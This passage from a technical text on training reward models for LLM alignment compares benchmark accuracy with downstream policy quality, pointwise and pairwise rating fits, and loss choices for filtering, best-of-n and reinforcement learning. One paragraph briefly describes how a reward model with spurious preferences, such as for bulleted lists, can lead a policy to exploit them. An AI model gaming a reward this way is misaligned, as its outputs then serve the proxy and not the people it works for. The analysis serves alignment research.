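In a larger comparison, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on tests of maths, coding and other skills. Average performance on these tests correlated with the reward model's benchmark score at 0.87. They also trained policies by PPO with 17 reward models. Reward models with very low benchmark scores tended to produce worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Performance dropped sharply when the reward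 model and the policy came from different starting models, even if the reward model had a top score.

Some of the proxy gap may come from testing on the wrong data. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) also trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in policy quality, while accuracy on CARE, a benchmark of cultural awareness, explained more than 60%.

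A reward model can also choose the right response for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models, which write an explanation before they choose a response. Their accuracies on three benchmarks differed by less than one percentage point, but reinforcement learning with Qwen3-14B kept improving the policy, while training with RRM-32B made it collapse. On the HelpSteer3 benchmark, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with explanations that didn't match the reference reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Two models are too few to establish the cause, but a reward model that prefers bulleted lists, for example, could easily choose correctly on a benchmark and then reward a policy for adding lists everywhere.

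### Ratings or differences between ratings

Some datasets contain numerical ratings, so developers can fit the ratings themselves or the differences between them. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Pointwise or Pairwise*, compare these options under the squared loss. They assume that the true reward is

r(x, y) = f(x, y) + b(x),

where the reward class contains f but may not contain the prompt-level term b. This term might reflect, for example, lower ratings on hard prompts. It has no effect on which response to a prompt is best.

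Fitting the ratings directly can produce the wrong ranking if b is related to the features. Suppose that within each prompt, an extra 100 words raises the rating by 1 point, but each extra 100 words in a prompt's average response length lowers all of its ratings by 2 points. Suppose also that the standard deviation of length is 100 words across prompt averages and 50 words within a prompt. A linear fit on length then gives a slope of −0.6 points per 100 words, so it ranks every pair of unequal length in the wrong order. Fitting the differences gives the correct slope of +1, because b cancels.

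For a finite reward class, Lee and colleagues' error bound for the direct fit includes a term for the misspecification caused by b that no amount of data removes, while the bound for the fit to differences has no such term. With linear rewards, however, either method can do better, because taking differences also discards information. Suppose b is zero and a feature varies ten times as much between prompts as within them. A direct fit can use all of that variation to estimate the feature's weight, whereas a fit to differences needs about 100 times as many ratings for the same precision.

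Taking differences helps only with misspecification that is the same for every response to a prompt. If the class doesn't contain f, the problems described in earlier sections remain.

### Matching the loss to the use

A filter that applies one threshold to all prompts needs scores that are comparable across prompts. Pairwise losses are a poor choice for this because they leave an arbitrary constant in each prompt's scores. Fitting ratings directly makes more sense, as does training a classifier on labels for whether a response is good enough. Only which side of the threshold a score falls on matters, so a bounded loss is reasonable if many labels are wrong. A filter that instead keeps the best response to each prompt is a form of best-of-n.

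Best-of-n is the strongest case for aiming at ranking error, especially when n is small. A low-temperature sigmoid loss discards nothing essential by ignoring magnitudes, provided that training can minimize it. Mistakes near the top of the ranking should still count more, so a list-based loss that emphasizes the top places is a better target when each prompt has many labelled responses. The labelled data should include the model's own highest-scoring responses, because a large n makes rare errors much more likely to matter.

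Reinforcement learning depends on the size of the gaps between rewards as well as their order, so a reward model for it should not be trained only to minimize ranking error. The logistic loss is a sensible default if preferences roughly follow the Bradley-Terry model and labellers disagree often enough to reveal the size of the gaps. If trustworthy ratings or payment amounts are available, the squared loss on their differences learns the gaps more directly. A developer who uses a bounded loss to withstand wrong labels should estimate the gaps separately before training a policy. With any of these losses, it is worth checking the reward's variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses, and repeating the check as the policy changes.
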